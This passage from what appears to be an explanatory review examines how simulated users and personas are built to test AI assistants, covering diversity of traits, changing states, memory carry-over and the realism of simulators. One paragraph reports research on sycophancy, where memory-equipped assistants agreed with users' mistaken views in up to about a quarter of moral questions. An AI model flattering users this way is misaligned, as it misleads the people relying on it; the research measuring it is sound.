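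On ten questionnaires that the search had not used, the best program reached a coverage of 0.82. Nemotron Personas, a set of 100,000 personas that Nvidia based on US demographic statistics, reached 0.73. A program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote when asked for high diversity reached 0.65, and giving the model only a name resulted in 0.44.

Paglieri and colleagues also compared the personas with real people. They took 1,000 people's answers to the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire, and had 100 personas from each method answer it.

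| Method | Personas within the human range | Share of the human range covered | KL divergence from human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best evolved program | 98.0% | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Program written by Claude | 100% | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron Personas | 100% | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Childhood memories (Concordia) | 100% | 44.0% | 3.73 |
| Name only | 100% | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The evolved program covered more of the human range and also came closest to the human proportions, even though its goal was an even spread. Real personalities are not evenly spread, but the other methods bunched their personas so tightly that an even spread was closer to the human distribution. The program still missed 37% of the human range, perhaps partly because it had only 100 personas. A sample of 100 real people would presumably leave gaps too, but the published table doesn't include that comparison. The human data came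 from people who took an online personality test, who are not a representative sample of the general population.

The Nemotron results need checking. The convex hull volume was 0.24 with 25 personas but only 0.08 with 100, and the average distance between personas fell from 2.56 to 0.90. Larger random samples from the same dataset should spread at least as widely on average, so something else must have changed between the two tests. The comparison with human data also used 100 personas, so the same problem may affect the 51.5% figure.

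A more basic limitation is that some personas state their own scores. In one published example, a former electrician says that his "AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Threat appraisal is one of the dimensions on that questionnaire. The questionnaires therefore partly measure whether a language model can convert a stated score, such as 0.91, into the matching answer, such as "strongly agree". Two tests that used free conversation and writing gave more encouraging results. When personas argued about a car crash, those from the simpler methods stayed polite and cooperative even when the car was badly damaged, while some from the evolved program lost their tempers. The evolved personas also told a wider range of jokes.

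In their simulation, Paglieri and colleagues erased each persona's memory after every question so that earlier answers would not influence later ones, a known problem in surveys. The results therefore cover only differences between people rather than changes within one person. A persona cannot, for example, become irritated by the tenth question. A company testing its medicines assistant would also want to know whether the personas differ in what they ask and how they react to a wrong answer, since people with very different attitudes may use the assistant in much the same way.

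### Correlated traits and implausible people

When testers sample several traits, they can match how common each one is and still get the combinations wrong. Ivey and colleagues estimated how common each level of their six traits was from 150 real participants per interview topic, mostly using self-reports. They then assigned traits to 30 simulated participants in the same proportions, but treated the traits as independent. Suppose 20% of people understand the questions poorly and 20% are unwilling to disclose much. If the traits are independent, 4% of people have both difficulties, or about one in 30. If half of those with one difficulty also have the other, the figure is 10%, or three in 30. People with both difficulties could well be the ones an AI interviewer serves worst.

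The simulation nevertheless predicted average results well. Ivey and colleagues ran five AI interviewers on three topics with 450 real people, then compared each interviewer's average scores with those from the simulation. Across 12 measures, the correlation averaged 0.86. But an average over 30 participants hardly changes if two of them have an unrealistic combination of traits, so this result is weak evidence that the simulation has the right number of very difficult interviews. Ivey and colleagues also left out the participants that a tester seeking coverage would most want, those who are hostile or have mental or physical impairments, because such people are rare and simulating them is complex and high-stakes.

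*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a testing system from PayPal, likewise draws each of the Big Five traits from its own bell curve. It raises scores below 0 to 0 and lowers scores above 1 to 1. If a tester wants a range of disagreeable people and sets the average agreeableness to 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 16% of the personas end up at exactly 0, the most disagreeable score possible.

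Independent traits are useful, though, when testers want to know which trait causes a problem. In one experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had ten personas question a data-analysis agent. The average relevance score of its answers ranged from 0.61 to 0.88 depending on the persona. Each persona had a different job, subject and personality, so the experiment can't show which of these made the difference, as the researchers point out. A second experiment kept the tasks the same and varied only personality. A support agent completed a payment in three steps with an impatient customer, but an anxious customer kept asking for clarification and used up all 15 steps.

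The second experiment also shows how easily testers can mistake noise for a difference between people. An AI judge failed the agent in two of 19 conversations, one with the impatient persona and one with an aggressive persona, both when the task was to fetch recent transactions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that personality predicts failure, but two failures are very weak evidence for that, especially as they had only one judged conversation for each combination of task and persona. When they repeated the impatient customer's task 16 times and checked whether the agent had reached the goal, it succeeded every time. This does not prove the original failure was a fluke, because the judge and the repeats measured different things.

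Large persona banks can be badly skewed even when every profile is plausible. Doan and colleagues' bank contains 743,010 adult personas from 177 countries, but they are younger, better educated and more at ease with technology than a representative population. Only 7.9% have low digital fluency. Indonesia has more personas than any other country, including China, which has about five times as many people. Doan and colleagues built the bank mainly to make training data more varied, so these proportions are not a mistake. But a tester who drew 100 personas at random would get only about eight with low digital fluency, and might mistake the results for the general public's experience.

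They also deliberately sampled occupations independently of region. Their early Swiss personas were too often watchmakers or software engineers, and those from Eastern Europe and Asia too often worked in farming. Sampling independently removes these stereotypes, but it also removes real differences between economies. That does little harm in a coverage sample, where a tester may want farmers from everywhere, but it would distort an estimate of how well a system serves the typical user in each country.

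Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve such correlations in *MatrAIx*, which describes 8.3 billion personas, about as many as there are people, on 1,290 dimensions. For the synthetic personas, a dependency graph specifies which characteristics influence others. For example, the chance of speaking good English depends on a persona's region and first language. Compatibility rules then exclude contradictions, such as a native speaker of English who knows no English. Of the roughly one million published personas, 599,847 are based on material from real people, including Wikipedia biographies, Amazon reviews and a survey of software developers. These sources introduce their own skews, because most people don't have a Wikipedia biography or work in software.

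Even with 8.3 billion personas available, testers still have to decide which few characteristics matter for their system and make sure that the sample spans those. Even if each of the 1,290 dimensions had only two possible values, there would be about 10³⁸⁸ combinations, and the collection would cover practically none of them.

Rules against implausible combinations can also remove real people. When Paglieri and colleagues used three language models to check 1,000 of their personas, the models rejected between 0.8% and 7.0%. One rejected persona was a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge fund manager, but a few people do leave finance to study medicine. A company that relied on a language model to judge plausibility would lose some of the unusual users it wanted to include, so it should check rejected combinations against survey data or its own records before deleting them.

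## Varying the same user across occasions

After choosing a good range of users, a company still has to decide how each user should vary between conversations. Four things can change, and the test needs to cover each one separately.

| What changes | Example | How long it lasts | How to build it into a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Amira is exhausted | Hours or days | Run one persona in several states, with a rule for moving between them |
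| Situation | She is asking about her child's medicine instead of her own | As long as the task | Give the same persona different tasks and surroundings |
| Lasting change | She has come to trust the assistant and no longer checks its answers | Months or more | Link the sessions, so that each one builds on earlier ones |
| Random fluctuation | She happens not to mention an allergy | One conversation | Repeat the same persona in the same state and situation |

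A person's state and situation often change together in real life. People who use an assistant late at night are usually tired, but they may also be asking about something that couldn't wait until morning. With simulated users, testers can separate tiredness from urgency by giving a rested persona an urgent question and an exhausted persona a trivial one.

### States and how they change

The simplest way to vary a user's state is to write it into the persona's instructions. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) describes simulated customers with five emotional states, each on a scale from 0 to 1: frustration, anxiety, trust, confidence and stress. Each state starts at a random value within a range that depends on the customer's profile, and the scenario then shifts it. In a payment dispute, for example, frustration rises by 0.25, anxiety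 rises by 0.20 and trust falls by 0.20.

These shifts move every customer's numbers by the same amount, except for customers already close to 0 or 1, so they contain no person-by-situation interaction. Real people respond differently to the same situation. The sleep studies found that how strongly sleep loss affects someone's attention is partly a trait, and in the invented example of users describing a medical problem, Boris lost twice as many details to tiredness as the average user. Testers who applied the average loss to everyone would not see how the assistant performs when Boris is at his worst. They can avoid this by giving each persona its own shifts, ideally based on measurements of real users.

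A test also needs a rule for how states begin and end. A simple one has two numbers, the chance that a rested user is exhausted by the next conversation and the chance that an exhausted user has recovered. In the long run,

share of conversations while exhausted = chance of becoming exhausted ÷ (chance of becoming exhausted + chance of recovering)

If a user has a 0.02 chance of becoming exhausted between one conversation and the next, and a 0.98 chance of recovering once exhausted, users are exhausted in 2% of conversations, and each spell almost always lasts only one conversation. If the chances are 0.002 and 0.1, the share is still about 2%, but the average spell lasts ten conversations (1 ÷ 0.1). Testers who draw a new state at random for each conversation are simulating the first case, so they will miss problems that arise only when a bad state persists.

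*HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants keep up with changing preferences, sets the probability and size of those changes using ratings that real people gave over time. Other simulators leave the changes to a language model. After every exchange, *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) uses a separate prompt to give a model the conversation so far and the user's current state, and the model returns an updated state. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) also updates the user's state at each turn, but stores slow-changing information, such as values and background, separately. It describes these records as control variables for the simulator, not as measurements of a real user's mind.

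A language model simulating a user may leave the user's state unchanged whatever happens, so a user who starts calm stays calm however badly the assistant behaves. *UXBench Pro* (2026) tracked simulated users' experience on four five-point scales. None of the four ratings changed in 8.2% to 82.0% of multi-turn conversations, depending on the model. Differences between user profiles were much clearer in this benchmark. "Silent" users gave explicit feedback, such as a dislike, in 7.8% of sessions, while "expressive" users did so in more than 97%.

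Models may also overreact. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, gave several models a personality questionnaire before and after telling them they were in a particular place or had been through a life event. When GPT-4o-mini was told it had been through a divorce, its extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, on scales with a maximum of 60. *PTCBENCH* concludes that models often react far more strongly than people do, but its figures are hard to compare. One table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average change after a divorce as 0.071, close to the human figure of 0.051, while the text reports changes of more than 12 points in the same model.

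### Linked sessions

To represent lasting change, testers need sessions that follow on from one another. The simulated users in *Momento* (2026) have goals and hidden states that develop over several sessions. They may change their preferences, break off a task or return to one they left unfinished. Memora, the benchmark in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), has much longer histories for its ten simulated personas, with an average of 155 sessions each over a week, 615 over a month or 1,991 over a quarter. These are very heavy users, with more than 20 sessions a day. Because there are only ten personas, testers can learn a lot from the benchmark about how an assistant handles outdated facts but little about which users it serves badly.

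*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) links sessions but keeps each user's preferences fixed, leaving changes over time to future work. This is reasonable for testing whether an assistant can learn preferences, but it can't show whether the assistant notices when one no longer applies.

Simulating a user's growing trust would need a separate rule. The medicine company could have a persona check slightly fewer answers after each session that goes well, and many more after it catches a mistake. The most dangerous moment may then be the first serious error after months of good service, when the user has almost stopped checking, and a test made up only of first conversations would never include it.

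### When the assistant remembers

If an assistant starts every conversation with no memory of earlier ones, the order of a user's states can't affect its answers. But many assistants now store notes about their users, so a state can influence conversations long after it has passed. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT's stored memories include emotions, such as a note that a user had been feeling lonely at times.

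Users of AI companions interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) described how a companion's memory of them can become outdated. One mentioned a companion's memory of a cold from weeks earlier. Another wanted a temporary mood forgotten, or kept for a week at most. A third complained that their companion still treated them as guarded even when they spoke openly.

Suppose Amira is exhausted one evening and tells the medicines assistant to keep its answers short. The assistant saves this as a preference. A week later, well rested, she asks whether three medicines are safe to combine, and the short answer leaves out a warning. She would have received the full answer if she had asked this question before the assistant saved the preference. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems and found a version of this problem. One system, which kept its notes in files, was better at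 selecting the right preference but also applied preferences in contexts where they did not belong.

How an earlier conversation ended can affect an assistant's later answers as much as what the user believed. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong, in assistants with memory. On moral questions, an assistant using the memory system Zep was sycophantic in 24.8% of cases if it had supported the user's mistaken view in the stored conversation, and in 15.7% if it had challenged it. When the user had then admitted the mistake, sycophancy dropped sharply in every system tested. *PersistBench* (2026) treats such influence as a failure whenever the right answer does not depend on who is asking.

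A larger study suggests that tests without user history miss much of what users see. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts. They also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models through a programming interface, with no memory. When asked to recommend five companies, the models without memory named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in people's own accounts.

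Memory may not explain the whole gap, because a chat product can also differ from the bare model in its hidden instructions and tools. In a more controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues used only the programming interface and placed another person's chat history before each of 514 exam questions. For 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini then gave at least one answer that it had not given in ten runs without a history. Some of these new answers would have appeared by chance in another ten runs without a history, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many.

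Testers can measure the effect of memory directly by holding the user's current state constant and varying what came before it. They might compare a rested Amira who was rested last time with a rested Amira who was exhausted last time. Any consistent difference in the assistant's responses is carry-over from the earlier state. It also helps to vary how long the bad state lasted, because an assistant that ignores one bad evening may treat a bad month as a permanent trait of the user.

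### The Chameleon tests of AI systems

Harry and colleagues used Chameleon, their Reddit dataset, to test whether AI systems respond to a user's state. They sorted its 5,001 posts into six psychological types, such as Distressed-Vulnerable and Driven-Assertive, and wrote a profile for each type. Three models (GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B) then answered 127 questions, once with each profile and once without a profile, which gave 2,667 answers in total. Of the questions, 77 came from opinion surveys and 50 were everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam.

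The researchers compared the answers using software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same question was 0.77 for Llama, 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Qwen. Answers with a profile differed from those without one by about 0.21 on average, regardless of the profile. Harry and colleagues conclude that the models are "state-blind", meaning that adding a profile changes their answers, but an anxious user and a confident one get essentially the same response.

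The prompts don't support this conclusion. They told the model "You are a person with the following characteristics" and instructed it to respond as that person, so the model was playing the user rather than an assistant answering the user. One of Llama's Distressed-Vulnerable answers includes the line "Am I overthinking this?", which an anxious user might write but an assistant would not. The experiment is therefore better evidence about simulated users than about how assistants treat real ones. The six profiles also differ in values, personality and attitudes to risk, so they describe six kinds of people as much as six states of one person.

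Even as a test of simulated users, the study doesn't show whether the profiles changed the answers more than chance would. With 127 questions, seven conditions and three models, 2,667 answers means one answer per combination, so we don't know how similar two answers to an identical prompt would have been. If that similarity is 0.83, the profiles made almost no difference, but if it is 0.95, they made a considerable one. The main statistical test doesn't settle this either, because it appears to compare how far each profile moved the answers from the baseline, and two profiles could move them equally far in opposite directions.

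Harry and colleagues also tested three reward models, which are programs that developers use in training to score a chatbot's answers. GPT-4o wrote one answer to each question with no user profile in the prompt. The reward models then scored each answer with and without a profile. The table shows how much each profile changed the score, in standard deviations.

| Reward model | Distressed-Vulnerable | Driven-Assertive | Nonconformist-Skeptical | Risk-Seeking-Detached | Self-Actualized | Supportive-Conventional |
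|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | +0.76 | +0.31 | +0.71 | +0.61 | +0.77 | +0.58 |
| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −1.11 | −0.89 | −1.16 | −0.91 | −0.90 |
| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.02 | −1.07 | −1.12 | −1.09 | −1.02 |

ArmoRM raised the score for all six user profiles, and the other two reward models lowered it for all six, so the direction of the change depended on the reward model, not the user's state. The paper emphasises that one reward model favours distressed users while another penalises them, but the same is true of the other five profiles. Adding any long description to the prompt might have had the same effect, which the researchers could have checked with an irrelevant text of equal length. Differences between states were smaller, spanning only 0.10 in Skywork, though the gap between the distressed and the driven user was 0.45 in ArmoRM.

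Harry and colleagues want chatbots to adapt their answers to the user's state, but they also want reward models to give an answer the same score whatever the user's state. These aims conflict because if every answer gets the same score for an anxious user as for a confident one, the best-scoring answer is the same for both, and training doesn't reward the chatbot for adapting. It would be better to require that scores change with the user's state only when the answer suits one user better than the other.

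### Harry and Feng's case against fixed personas

Harry and Feng argue that a fixed persona, however detailed, can't reproduce how a particular person responds to a situation. Their alternative draws on identity economics, in which a situation brings out one of a person's several identities, such as parent or employee, along with the norms for acting in that role. In their design, a rule chooses the identity that the situation activates, and the language model then acts it out.

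They propose comparing a simulated population with a real one in three respects:

- the between-person share of variance, or ICC
- the amount of person-by-situation interaction
- the person-specific signal, which is how well each simulated person's unusual responses match those of the real person they represent

The third part requires splitting the interaction into what is typical of a person's type and what is specific to that person. In the earlier table of people who checked the assistant's answers, Amira checked 2.75 more late at night than her average and the hour would predict. Perhaps people of her type, who know they are unreliable when tired, typically check 2 more. The other 0.75 would then be specific to Amira, and Harry and Feng count a simulation as capturing her only if it tracks that remainder. They exclude the typical part because a language model could guess it from her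 type.

A system with a fixed persona gives the language model a persona and a situation, so the output depends only on those two inputs and on chance. The proof assumes that neither the persona nor the situation in which the person appears contains information about the person-specific remainder beyond what the person's type and demographics reveal. Under some technical conditions about independence, the output then contains no such information either, and its correlation with the remainder is exactly zero.

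Either assumption can fail. A persona based on an interview may record that Amira double-checks everything when she is tired. The situations people choose can also be informative about them, because people who know they lose their temper in political arguments may avoid political forums. Assigning people to situations at random removes the second problem, but the Reddit users in Chameleon chose their own subreddits.

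### How much the proof adds

The assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. If neither input contains information about how Amira responds to tiredness, no program can extract it, whether or not the persona is fixed. The proof does make clear that a larger model can't supply the missing information. Harry and Feng also claim that richer personas can't help, but this is true only if the added details reveal nothing about how the person responds to situations. Adding a sentence about what Amira does when tired would make her persona richer and break the first assumption, even if the persona stayed fixed across occasions.

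Their own design has the same limitation. Its rule for picking an identity uses only the person's stored traits and the situation, and the stored information doesn't change. Harry and Feng write that a system with an extra step still belongs to the fixed-persona family if that step uses only the persona and the situation. Their design could avoid this limitation by storing information about how each person responds to situations, but a fixed persona could store the same information. The limitation depends on whether anyone has observed the person in more than one situation and recorded the result.

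They also derive a limit for cases where the assumptions hold only approximately:

largest possible covariance = 4M² × √(leak ÷ 2)

*M* is the size of the largest residual, and the leak is the information that the persona and situation reveal about the person-specific remainder, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Harry and Feng take this to mean that a small leak allows only a small correlation, but the limit is too loose to be useful for ratings on a five-point scale. If no residual exceeds one point, a leak of a thousandth of a bit allows a covariance of 0.074. In the Chameleon data, the entire interaction variance for extraversion is 0.072, so even a perfect simulator would stay within the limit.

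### Results on the Reddit data

Harry and Feng then compared three kinds of simulated user with Chameleon's 1,667 real ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every user and rated itself on the Big Five traits. The first kind had a fixed persona based on the user's scores for values, motivation and attitudes to risk. The second added the name of the subreddit, and the third also added an identity that the subreddit activated.

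| | Real posts | Fixed persona | Fixed persona and subreddit | Activated identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC for extraversion | 0.019 | 0.954 | 0.861 | 0.023 |
| ICC for agreeableness | 0.009 | 0.933 | 0.891 | 0.574 |
| ICC for conscientiousness | 0.022 | 0.901 | 0.800 | 0.585 |
| ICC for neuroticism | −0.007 | 0.828 | 0.596 | −0.248 |
| ICC for openness | 0.020 | 0.930 | 0.846 | 0.489 |
| Average ICC | 0.013 | 0.909 | 0.799 | 0.285 |
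| Average person-specific correlation | – | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.004 |

Differences between people made up about 1% of the variance in the real data, compared with 91% with fixed personas, 80% when the prompt also named the subreddit, and 29% with activated identities. The 80% result is a fairer test of a fixed persona than the 91% result, which was almost guaranteed. The prompt behind the 91% result mentioned only "a short post online", so the model received the same text for all three of a user's subreddits, and its ratings could differ only by chance.

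The 29% makes the activated identities look better than they were, because the average includes an ICC of −0.248 for neuroticism. The other four traits average 0.42. With this many users, chance can't explain such a negative ICC for neuroticism. It means that neuroticism differed more between subreddits for one simulated user than between two randomly chosen users, which is no more realistic than being too consistent.

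The comparison also uses two different measures. The real scores came from software and GPT-4o analysing people's posts, and most of their variance is probably noise. The simulated users rated themselves directly, which involves much less noise and so produces a higher ICC. A fair test would have each simulated user write a post, then score it with the same tools. Until then, we can't tell from the gap between 80% and 1% how much more consistent simulated users are than real ones.

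None of the three versions captured much that was specific to a person. Their average correlations were all below about 0.04, the smallest the test could reliably detect. Noise in the real scores also limits the correlation any simulator could reach. If about 6% of the scores' variance is real information, as the poor agreement between the two scoring methods suggested, even a perfect simulator couldn't exceed about 0.24 (√0.06). The near-zero results fit the proof, but they don't show that activated identities work any better.

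The measure itself may be flawed. The plain fixed persona had small but statistically significant correlations on three traits. Harry and Feng attribute such values to information leaking from users' posts and their choice of subreddit, but this version wasn't given the subreddit, so it can't have responded to it. The correlations may instead come from the calculation, which subtracts an average for each subreddit. Of the 645 subreddits, 604 supplied fewer than ten posts, and averages based on so few posts can leave ordinary differences between people in the residuals.

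### The advertising study

The other test was an attempt to reproduce a published survey of 829 Black adults in the United States. Each respondent saw an advertisement for a clinical trial with one of four themes: contributing to science, benefiting the community, managing blood pressure or earning compensation. No theme was significantly more effective overall. But relative to the science advertisement, people with high or low trust in the healthcare system responded less favourably to the blood-pressure advertisement than people with neutral trust did. This gave six negative coefficients, one for high trust and one for low trust on each of three questions.

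Harry and Feng had 6,632 simulated people respond to the same advertisements and counted how many of the six coefficients had the right sign. Guessing would get three right on average.

| Version | Correct signs, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Fixed persona | 5 |
| Fixed persona and a sentence naming the theme | 0 |
| Activated identity | 2 |
| Activated identity, adjusted for the blood-pressure theme | 1 |

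The activated identities could hardly have succeeded, because the simulation had no mechanism for making one theme work differently at both extremes of trust. One identity, Medical Skeptic, makes people wary of research. Its chance of becoming active depended mainly on trust: 70% for people with low trust, 35% for neutral and 15% for high, before small adjustments. These chances were the same for every advertisement, so the simulation reproduced only the general effect of trust, with average appeal rising from 2.41 to 3.42 out of 5. Choosing the right identity is harder than getting the language model to respond in it, which worked well. When the same simulated person happened to respond both as a Medical Skeptic and in another identity, the skeptical response was 1.76 points lower for appeal on average.

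The fixed persona's five correct signs are also weak evidence, since adding one sentence left none correct. Harry and Feng traced the change to one group, neutral people who saw the science advertisement. That group is the baseline for every coefficient, and its average appeal score rose from 3.09 to 3.49. The published survey's coefficients depend on the same group, which had only about 70 people if respondents were spread evenly across groups. An unusual result there could have made all six coefficients negative, and only three of them were statistically significant at the 5% level. Another survey might not find the pattern that the simulation failed to reproduce.

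Each real respondent saw one advertisement, so the survey can't show how any individual's response changes between situations.

### When consistency is the right aim

Many developers of simulated users instead try to make each persona behave the same way every time. *Stable Personas* (2026) calls stability a prerequisite for social simulation. It found that personas described themselves consistently, but raters saw less of the persona in the simulated user's behaviour as a conversation went on.

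Yu, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM*, present PersonaTester, a tool in which language models imitate crowdworkers, the people whom companies recruit online to test software. They derived nine personas from 1,500 records of real testing sessions. For example, one persona works through an app methodically and enters short, valid text, while another jumps around and enters invalid text. Each persona carried out each task five times. The similarity between a persona's runs was often close to or above 0.9, compared with 0.31 to 0.7 for the same program without a persona, and the researchers count this consistency as success.

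Consistent personas are useful for finding software bugs. Each persona found between 29 and 38 bugs that crashed an app, compared with 22 for the program without a persona. Because the personas are consistent, developers can repeat a run that caused a crash and attribute a difference between two runs to the personas instead of to chance. A company comparing two versions of its assistant wants consistency for the same reason.

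Consistency isn't evidence of realism, though. Yu and colleagues did not report how similar one human tester's sessions are to one another. They could probably measure this, since their source has about 23,000 reports from just over 1,100 people, or roughly 20 each. If sessions by the same real tester had a similarity of 0.6, a score of 0.9 would mean the personas are too rigid. The researchers also labelled individual sessions rather than people, so a real person may move between several of the nine personas.

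Testers can require some of a simulated user's traits to stay the same and others to change. A simulated patient should have the same age, allergies and prescriptions in every conversation, unless the test includes a new diagnosis, but how patiently she reads an answer should depend on her state, such as tiredness. Such a change is useful only if it follows the state the tester set and ends when that state does. A persona that gradually fades during a long conversation doesn't realistically simulate tiredness, because nobody chose that change and the persona may not recover.

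### A crossed plan

To study people and states together, the medicine company could run each of 40 personas in six states, perhaps rested, exhausted, anxious, hurried, irritated and distracted. The task would stay the same so that the situation doesn't vary with the state. Running each combination three times would give 720 conversations. The company could then average the results by persona to compare people, or by state to compare states.

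| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Averages of the 40 personas, from 18 conversations each | How much service differs between users |
| Averages of the six states, from 120 conversations each | How a state affects the average user |
| The 240 combinations of persona and state, after removing both averages | Which users a state affects unusually (the interaction) |
| The three repeats within each combination | Random fluctuation |

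As in the earlier example with two situations, the analyst has to subtract the noise from the other estimates, and also subtract the interaction from the estimates for people and states. The test has equal numbers of conversations in each state, but real use does not, so the company must reweight the results before estimating average quality.

The best split between personas and repeats depends on what the company wants to know. For the average difference between two states, such as exhausted and rested, the standard error is

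√(2 × (interaction variance + noise variance ÷ repeats) ÷ personas)

With the variances from the earlier example, 3 for the interaction and 2 for noise, this is 0.43 details. Ten times as many repeats would reduce it only to 0.39, because the 40 personas would still respond differently to exhaustion. Using 120 personas with one repeat each would reduce it to 0.29 with the same total of 720 conversations. But without repeats, the company could not separate the interaction from noise.

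Three repeats are still few for judging any one persona. The standard error of a single persona's difference between two states is √(2 × 2 ÷ 3), or about 1.15 details. A loss of four details, like Boris's, would stand out, but a loss of two would not. With 40 personas, chance alone would put about two of the measured differences more than two standard errors from their true values. The company should therefore run new repeats of any persona that looks unusual before redesigning the assistant for similar users.

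If the assistant has a memory, each persona should go through the six states in sequence, and the company should wipe the memory before the next repeat. Six orders are enough for each state to directly follow every other state exactly once. The 40 personas with three repeats each make 120 sequences, or 20 for each order. If each persona goes through three different orders, its repeats will differ because of order as well as noise. The company can separate the two by running the same 720 conversations with the memory switched off.

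## Checking language models that play the users

The medicine company's 720 conversations will be informative only if its simulated users behave enough like real ones. Developers make a language model play a user by giving it written instructions with a persona, a state and a goal, such as finding out whether two medicines are safe together. The model writes an opening message and the assistant answers. The testing program then gives the model the conversation so far, and the model writes the user's next message. The exchange continues until the model signals that the user has finished or the conversation reaches a maximum length. Other simulators predict actions instead of writing messages. For example, a simulator might use a video's description to predict whether a particular person would "like" it.

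A simulated population can match real users on average and still vary in the wrong way. Suppose that, on some measure of how people write, real users have a between-person variance of 5 and a within-person variance of 5. If the simulated users have variances of 10 and 0, the total variance is the same, but no simulated user ever changes. If the simulated variances are 1 and 1, the ICC is 0.5 in both populations, but the simulation leaves out most of the unusual users and most of the days when a user writes unusually. Testers therefore have to compare both variances, as well as the ICC, with those of real users.

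### Action rates on a video platform

Few comparisons follow the same people for long enough to do this. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniBehavior, a benchmark built from three months of logs in 2025 from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The logs cover 22 kinds of action across videos, live streams, advertisements, shopping and search. The researchers grouped users by demographics, activity and interests, then took the most typical member of each group, so the sample is closer to a coverage sample than a representative one.

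In each of 6,000 tasks, a language model received a user's profile, some of that user's earlier actions and a new scene, and predicted what the user would do. The 11 models tested dated from late 2025 or earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 44.6 points out of 100, while human annotators with the same information averaged 56.1.

To compare the two kinds of variation, Chen and colleagues summarised behaviour as a list of 19 rates, such as how often a user liked or shared something. They measured how far apart these lists were within one user's history and between different users. For real users, the typical within-user distance was about 0.29 times the between-user distance. For simulated users, the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87, so behaviour varied almost as much within one simulated user as between different ones.

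These ratios give rough ICCs. If the distances grow in proportion to standard deviations, the ICC is 1 minus the square of the ratio, or about 0.92 for real users and 0.24 to 0.51 for simulated ones. If they grow in proportion to variances, the ICC is 0.71 for real users and 0.13 to 0.30 for simulated ones. The real users' ICC is high partly because a rate averages over many actions and partly because the researchers chose users who differed. But the simulators imitated the same 200 people, so the choice of users can't explain the gap.

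Noise could explain some of it. The 6,000 tasks are only 30 per user, and rates calculated from 30 scenes fluctuate a lot. The comparison is fair only if the real users' rates come from equally few scenes. A ratio also can't show whether simulated people are too alike, as Chen and colleagues conclude, or whether each one is too changeable.

The prediction task may contribute to this. The models ran at a temperature of 0.1, at which a language model nearly always picks its most probable answer. If one user likes 5% of videos and another likes 15%, "no like" is usually the best prediction for both, so even a well-informed model could fail to reproduce the difference between them.

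Chen and colleagues report that simulators overestimated engagement, such as likes and purchases, by 40–60%. Real users responded positively less than 10% of the time. If the overestimate is relative to the real rate, a user who likes 10% of videos would like 14–16% in the simulation. If it is in percentage points, the simulated user would like 50–70%.

Real customers were also often strongly negative in customer-service chats, typically using words such as "refund", "fake" and "hurry up", while simulated customers stayed neutral or positive and favoured phrases such as "could you" and "may I ask". A company that relied on simulated customers would rarely see how its assistant handles angry customers, whether they are always short-tempered or have just received a third wrong answer.

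### Comparing whole conversations

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 simulators on a different task, talking with a chatbot. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs, and had a language model extract the user's goal from each one. They then gave that goal to the simulator, which pursued it in a new conversation with another chatbot, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

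A language model described the user's behaviour in every conversation, real and simulated, under six headings, such as how the user makes requests, provides background and responds to answers. Software converted each description into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted these into 500 groups of similar behaviour. If P is the share of real conversations in each group, Q is the share of simulated ones, and M is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

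JS = ½ × Σ P × log(P ÷ M) + ½ × Σ Q × log(Q ÷ M)

It is 0 when the shares are identical. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.69 when no group contains both real and simulated conversations.

| Compared with the real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion, trained to simulate people | 0.247 | 0.531 |
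| UserLM-8b, trained to simulate users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

With 5,000 conversations in each set and 500 groups, chance alone would produce a divergence of about 0.025 between two samples from the same population. The two sets of real users are therefore practically indistinguishable by this method, but even the best simulator is far from both. In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative. It rarely reproduced terse, businesslike or commanding users, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users seldom show.

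Some of the gap may come from the chatbots rather than the simulators. Real users talked to ChatGPT and simulated users talked to Qwen, and someone who gets a complete answer has less reason to correct it. The figures for other real users don't include this effect, because both sets talked to ChatGPT.

The method also can't show whether the missing variation is between people or within one person, because it treats every conversation separately. A simulator that gave each user a fixed style could still have a divergence of 0 when real users change theirs, if the overall mix of styles was right. As with the user types in SWE-chat, testers would have to check how often conversations by the same person fall into the same group.

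The simulators in this study received a goal but no persona, so little besides the goal could make them differ from one another. The results describe what language models do by default, and a company that gives its simulators detailed personas might see more variety.

### How agents' scores change

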